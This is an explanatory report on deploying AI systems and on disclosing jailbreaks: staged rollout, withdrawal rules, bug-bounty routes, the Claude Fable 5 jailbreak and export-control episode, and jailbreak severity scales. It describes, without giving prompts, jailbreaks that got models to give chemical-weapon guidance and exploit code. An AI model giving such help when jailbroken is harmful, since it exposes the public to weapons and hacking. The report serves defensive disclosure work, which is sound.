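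Developers also release models in stages. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before it reaches the public. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Staging works only if the developer can withdraw the model, which it can't do after publishing the weights.

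A small first stage reduces the damage if the tests were wrong. Suppose the assistant's real rate is one harmful draft in 10,000, ten times the limit. If it drafted every reply for a year, 20 harmful answers would reach patients. In a first stage of 100,000 messages, it would write about ten harmful drafts, and one would reach a patient. The hospital would expect only one harmful draft if the assistant met its limit, so ten would be a clear signal to stop. Even if the first stage produced no harmful drafts, it would be too small to confirm that the assistant met the limit.

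The hospital should write down its conditions for withdrawal before it starts, because people who have come to depend on a system will find reasons to keep it. If the assistant produces harmful drafts exactly at the limit, staff should catch about 4.5 a quarter. Under a rule to suspend the assistant when staff catch nine or more, the hospital would suspend this one in about 4% of quarters, and one that produces three times as many harmful drafts in about 92%. A low count may mean that staff have stopped noticing harmful drafts, so the hospital has to keep planting some and checking how many staff catch.

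Someone must also decide what happens after an urgent alarm while the facts are unclear. OpenAI expects its teams to pause the affected activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The hospital could apply the same rule to reports of dangerous answers and keep the assistant off until a clinician has cleared it.

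None of these rules will help if the hospital can't manage without the assistant. The hospital receives about 5,500 messages a day, and if it has cut its nursing staff to pay for the assistant, nobody will be free to answer them when it has to switch the assistant off.

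## Reporting, grading and fixing vulnerabilities

After the hospital starts using its assistant, people outside the hospital will keep finding flaws in the underlying model, and some will want to report them to the developer. Each flaw stays in every product that uses the model until someone acts on the report, so a buyer needs to know who receives these reports and what they do with them.

Software companies and the people who find flaws in their products eventually settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the affected developers first and publishes the flaw after an agreed period for fixing it, traditionally a few months. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) calls this a hard-won compromise and argues that AI developers have mostly failed to adopt it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper is a research manager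 at MATS, a non-profit that does AI safety research. Both have reported jailbreaks, so they know the process well but see it from the researcher's side.

### From discovery to publication

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak for the public chatbot. If all goes well, the report leads to a fix like this:

1. The researcher sends the operator the exact prompts, the answers, the date and the number of attempts, and tells nobody else.
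2. The operator's staff try to reproduce the jailbreak. They have to try many times, because a prompt that works one time in five will fail three times in a row about half the time.
3. They grade how serious the jailbreak is, which determines how fast they act.
4. They fix it, for example by retraining a filter or withdrawing a tool.
5. They retest with the original prompts, with new variants, and with harmless requests that the fix might block by mistake.
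6. They warn other developers whose models may have the same weakness. If the danger is serious, this can't wait for the fix, because those developers' users are exposed in the meantime.
7. The researcher and the operator publish an account that lets customers judge the danger without showing anyone how to repeat the attack.

For ordinary software, long-established institutions help with much of this. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has taken reports of flaws, arranged fixes with all the affected companies and then published advisories. No company can suppress a finding indefinitely, because none controls the process. Publicly known flaws also receive a CVE identifier, a number that lets people confirm they are discussing the same flaw, and usually a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10.

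Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021, was in a free logging component used by a vast number of programs. Its identifier is CVE-2021-44228, and its severity score is 10 out of 10. An administrator could use the identifier to look up which products were affected, then install a corrected version and check the version number to confirm the repair.

A jailbreak usually has no such number. A hospital that reads about one in the news may not be able to find out which versions of the model the jailbreak works on, or whether the developer has fixed it.

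### Why a jailbreak is harder to patch

A programmer can repair a flaw like Log4Shell by changing the faulty code, but a jailbroken model has no faulty line to change. The developer can train the model or a filter on examples of the attack, but can't be sure how well that training will generalize to variants of it. ChatGPT, for example, learned to count the letters in "strawberry" but still miscounted those in "cranberry". A retest therefore measures only how often the system blocks the variants that the testers tried, and can't show that the flaw is gone.

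Fixing a vulnerability in a generative AI system may also make the product worse. A filter that blocks more attacks is likely to block more legitimate requests too, whereas a corrected logging component works as well as the old one.

The same attack technique may work on several companies' models, but each developer has to train and test its own fix because their models and filters differ. With the Log4Shell flaw, by contrast, every affected company could install the same corrected component.

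AI developers have one advantage in fixing vulnerabilities, because most leading models run on the developer's own servers and a new filter protects every user as soon as it is switched on. Log4Shell stayed dangerous long after the fix came out because thousands of organisations had to install it themselves. Developers that have published their model's weights lack this advantage, since they can't add a filter to the copies other people run.

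### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

The routes open to a researcher differ greatly between developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found these in August 2026:

| Developer | Route for reporting jailbreaks | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bug bounty for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Researchers must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic | Bug bounty for the same subjects | Researchers must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement |
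| Anthropic | Separate channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Open to anyone, with no confidentiality agreement and no payment |
| Google | Feedback button and legal complaint form in the product | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply |
| Meta | No specific route | Its vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks |

Bug bounties pay people for reporting flaws. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) limit theirs to conventional security flaws, such as a way into another user's account. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address instead. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received no personal reply.

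Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google as saying that it excludes jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They dispute this, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if Google is right, a slow fix is not a reason to refuse detailed reports, since a developer that needs months to fix a problem has more reason to want early notice.

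Google relies instead on the reporting tools inside its products. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form explaining why it is illegal. These tools may work for a single offensive answer, but they don't let a researcher describe a method that would produce thousands of dangerous ones. Google also doesn't acknowledge a thumbs-down or let the sender track it.

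The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it runs a broader set of evaluations. But OpenAI's grade was only a C+, the same as Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. These grades cover how companies assess risk in general, so they are weak evidence of whether a particular vulnerability report would reach the right person.

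Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies leave some vulnerability reports unanswered because they fear lawsuits. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that developers who document a danger may be creating evidence for anyone who later sues them for negligence. This gives companies a motive to ignore reports, but nobody has shown that any company ignored one for this reason. Outsiders can't tell whether a company left a report unanswered for fear of a lawsuit or because it had too few staff.

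### Confidentiality and the case for secrecy

The two companies that offer bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks require participants to keep almost everything confidential. Anthropic forbids them to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

There is a serious case for keeping jailbreaks secret, because criminals can use a working one as soon as they read it, and some are looking for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and planning attacks. Jailbreaks may also need to stay secret longer than ordinary software vulnerabilities, because a reworded prompt may still work after the fix, or the original may work on another company's model. If a jailbreak produced real instructions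 for a weapon, those instructions remain dangerous even after the model is fixed.

These reasons support withholding prompts and answers, and the critics agree. But as with system cards, the reasons don't justify hiding other information, such as whether a jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the fix took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms after the fix or after a set period, and to tell governments and other affected developers about it at any time.

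It is unclear whether someone who has signed one company's agreement may warn another company about the same jailbreak, and the question is urgent. An agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum partly remedies this. They signed it in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum's six members in June 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director's testimony in *The AI Security Landscape*. SpaceXAI was not a member. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the arrangement.

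Confidentiality terms can also drive away the people a bounty is supposed to attract. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign such an agreement to report a company's faults to it, perhaps for no money. She was speaking of security research in general, but users of the programmers' forum Hacker News similarly complained that participants in OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 have no recourse if OpenAI rejects their submissions, and still have to keep quiet.

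Some researchers publish on social media instead, and Anthropic has written that a malicious researcher may have reason to sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels. A developer can run a reporting channel without a confidentiality agreement, as Anthropic does for cyber jailbreaks. It lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing with the company, and they may report the same jailbreak to other companies. But the channel pays nothing, and Anthropic set it up for Fable 5, which it has since replaced twice, so researchers would need to check that it covers the current version.

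### The Claude Fable 5 episode

Anthropic opened the cyber channel after a jailbreak led the US government to restrict one of its models. On 9 June 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5, along with a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, for a small group of trusted partners only. Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

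On 12 June the government imposed export controls on both models, citing national security. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

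The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after 19 days. A hospital assistant running on Fable 5 would have stopped working without warning, even if it had never given a patient a bad answer.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of what Amazon found, though Anthropic is an interested party with a product to bring back and a reputation to repair. It says the researchers prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It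 concludes that the method gave access only to routine defensive work.

Anthropic had set its filters to block some requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It calls this a safety margin and says the jailbreak unlocked only requests within it, which would mean the failure did little harm.

The comparison with other models is good evidence that the particular answers in Amazon's report added little to what attackers already had, but it is weaker evidence about the method. A prompt that gets a powerful model to search for flaws might have found harder ones in different software, even though weaker models could match its first few results. Anthropic says the method exposed none of Mythos's unique abilities, but an outsider would need Amazon's report and the test records to check this. Amazon helped review the evidence and then worked with Anthropic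 to draft a scale for grading jailbreaks. That suggests the two companies remained on good terms, but it doesn't show that Amazon agreed the finding was minor.

The government's public statements were brief. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked closely with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In an earlier letter to the company, quoted in *Fable's Return and Fallout*, he said the negotiations had made "significant progress". Neither remark gives the government's view of how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it is hard to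 see why a single report justified shutting the model off.

Anthropic's fix was a new classifier, which it trained with the government's help. It says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If 1% of attempts still got through, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through at least once in 69 attempts, though Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help. The 99% figure doesn't cover adapted versions of the technique.

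The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming and debugging. Anthropic admits this but gives no rate, so a company that used Fable for programming would have had to measure the change on its own work.

Developers still can't tell what kind of finding would make the government act again. The White House has talked to OpenAI and Anthropic about a framework for judging the cyber risks of new models, but doesn't plan to publish the details, according to Semafor's *View*. The White House is asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. AI safety advocates have criticised the secrecy. Semafor's columnist agrees that it doesn't inspire confidence, since nobody approves medicines or tests the safety of cars by a secret method. But the columnist argues that there isn't much to hide yet, because nobody can certify a model as safe,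 and that the government has strategic reasons to keep what it learns about hacking abilities private. Those reasons may justify withholding test results, but the government could still tell developers what would count as failing.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Anthropic argued after the episode that developers and governments had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. The newsletter Resilient Cyber similarly argues from the history of software that organisations need a standard measure of severity to decide what to fix first when a class of security problem will never be fully solved.

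In July Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS. The grader scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- capability gain, meaning how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available;
- breadth, meaning how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for;
- ease of weaponisation, meaning how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
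- discoverability, meaning how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The scores add up to one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the grading stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

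A grader can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it when no fix is possible soon, or when the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another open flaw. They can also raise it because of a single output, such as a new and critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique that produced it is unreliable.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would receive a serious grade because the capability gain would be large. A jailbreak that produced the same finding today would be graded CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the finding would give an attacker nothing new.

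CVSS rates a flaw in a piece of software, while CJS rates what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's resources. Log4Shell's CVSS base score is still 10 because the flaw is as dangerous as ever on a computer that nobody has updated. A jailbreak's CJS grade can fall as attackers' other resources improve, so any grade needs a date. An old CJS-3 might be a CJS-1 by now, and a supplier that quotes a low grade should say which tools it used for the comparison.

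### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. The Tom's Hardware article *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes it as strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, although the site has not confirmed that Anthropic helped write it. The resemblance is unsurprising because Anthropic had been working on its draft with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and all four companies belong to the Forum.

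The Forum's framework also has four scores, each from zero to three:

| Forum's name | Anthropic's name | Score of zero | Score of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Breadth of capability gain | Works for one action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation |
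| Ease of deployment | Ease of weaponisation | An expert has to steer it | A novice can run a largely automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Discoverability | Takes great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

Apart from the names, the main change is in how the scores combine. The Forum groups the first two as severity and the last two as likelihood, then adds them to produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits the effect of the other scores in both directions. The top of the capability gain scale is also different. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak gets the highest score, four, if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum compares the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards. A jailbreak that completely unlocked a weak model would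 seem to fit the descriptions of both a three and a zero, so the Forum will need to clarify which takes priority.

A zero means that the developer should handle the jailbreak under its ordinary policies. The Forum stresses that the jailbreak may still be harmful. The framework is still a draft, so any Forum rating that a supplier quotes this year is provisional. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then. Kumari notes that it also plans to test this first version on different jailbreaks.

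### What the scales leave out

Grading a jailbreak by what it adds to existing tools helps a developer decide what to fix first. But if one company protects its model badly, the help attackers can get from that model may count as already available, which would lower the grades of similar jailbreaks of every other model. If jailbreaks of all developers' models gave the same dangerous help, each could score zero. Tom's Hardware gives less protected language models as an example of the alternatives that can reduce a score. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, an attacker could develop a universal jailbreak for cyber requests to Grok 4.5 for about $24.

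Anthropic says the Fable 5 jailbreak would probably receive the lowest grade on its proposed scale, or close to it, because other models could do the same things. That grade may be right, but Anthropic proposed the scale just after the government had shut down its product over that jailbreak, which is a good reason for someone else to test the scale on other companies' cases.

Keeping a technique secret can also lower its grade. In Anthropic's draft, a technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the full score if it is posted online. The low score makes sense if nobody else finds the technique. But if it leads the developer to treat the report as less urgent, users are exposed for longer to anyone else who finds it.

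0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a different score, which rises with the number of models and companies affected and with how easily an attacker can adapt the technique to a new purpose. This would help an organisation decide whom to warn, but a measure of capability gain would be more useful to a developer deciding how quickly to fix its own product.

These grades are of limited value if developers grade themselves, because a company that wants to say its model withstood outside testing has a reason to call a successful attack minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the shared scale but want developers to publish their grading rules in enough detail for a specialist to apply them. They also want an independent expert to hear appeals and companies to publish how often they overrule that expert.

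Neither scale is much use to the benefits office, because both cover jailbreaks for hacking, and Anthropic's cyber classifiers leave out fraud. A letter that tricks the agent into diverting one claimant's payment gives no attacker a new hacking ability, but it is what the office fears. Kumari reports that Microsoft advises judging an incident by its consequences instead of by the technique. The office could grade a flaw by how much money or how many records an attacker could reach, how many letters the attack would take, and how soon a person would notice. A trick that makes the agent request a change to a bank account can wait for a routine repair if the database blocks all such changes, but if the database allows them, the office should switch off that permission the same day.

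### Protecting researchers and passing reports on

A researcher who looks for jailbreaks usually has to break the developer's rules, because the usage policy forbids asking for harmful answers. The developer could close the researcher's account or threaten legal action. Many companies offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish people who look for security flaws in good faith. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that it may not cover jailbreaks if the company's programme excludes them. Criminals ignore such rules, so the uncertainty mainly discourages people who would report what they find.

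A useful safe harbour would therefore explicitly cover jailbreaks, and would protect the researcher's account as well as rule out a lawsuit. It would also need limits on how researchers test. For example, a researcher can demonstrate a cyber jailbreak on a test network instead of attacking a real one, and can stop once the model has clearly begun to give help it is supposed to refuse.

Companies that handle researchers badly may lose control of when a flaw becomes public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities. They treat the case as a warning to companies that make excessive legal threats or break their promises.

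Their longer-term proposal is an independent clearing house, modelled on CERT/CC. It would accept reports all year, check who sent them, and grade each one by a common standard with help from outside specialists. It would then warn all the affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time and agree a deadline for the fix. After that, the researcher could publish and receive credit and a payment from a developer-funded pool. The clearing house would also publish how often each model was jailbroken, how serious the jailbreaks were and how long the fixes took. Developers now rarely have to reveal any of this, since incident-reporting laws mostly concern actual disasters.

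The clearing house would be a target for theft because it would hold working jailbreaks for every leading model. If the developers pay for it, it will also need protection from them when it gives one of their products a bad grade. If a developer refuses to take part, the clearing house can't force it to fix anything, although it could publish the refusal.

In July 2026 a group from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, which sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. This lets researchers without contacts at the developers use an established intermediary. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that anyone can inspect its code. The project is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond. The US government is also setting up a clearing house for cyber vulnerabilities under an executive order of 2 June. Anthropic has promised to take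 part and to notify officials of significant jailbreaks.

Under these arrangements, developers and governments get the first warnings. The hospital and the benefits office would hear later, if at all, even though they may be able to protect themselves before a fix is ready, for example by switching off a tool or having staff check more of the output. The supplier's contractual duty to report failures should therefore also cover serious flaws, even if it has to withhold the attack technique. The supplier should send a second notice once it has fixed and retested the model. The contracts should also allow the hospital and the benefits office to test the system and report what they find to other affected parties.

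They also need a way to receive reports. A nurse who sees a dangerous draft, or a claimant whose address changes without explanation, won't know about CERT/CC or HackerOne, the service that runs Anthropic's cyber channel. Both will tell whoever answers the phone, so that person needs to know what to write down and who has the authority to switch the system off.
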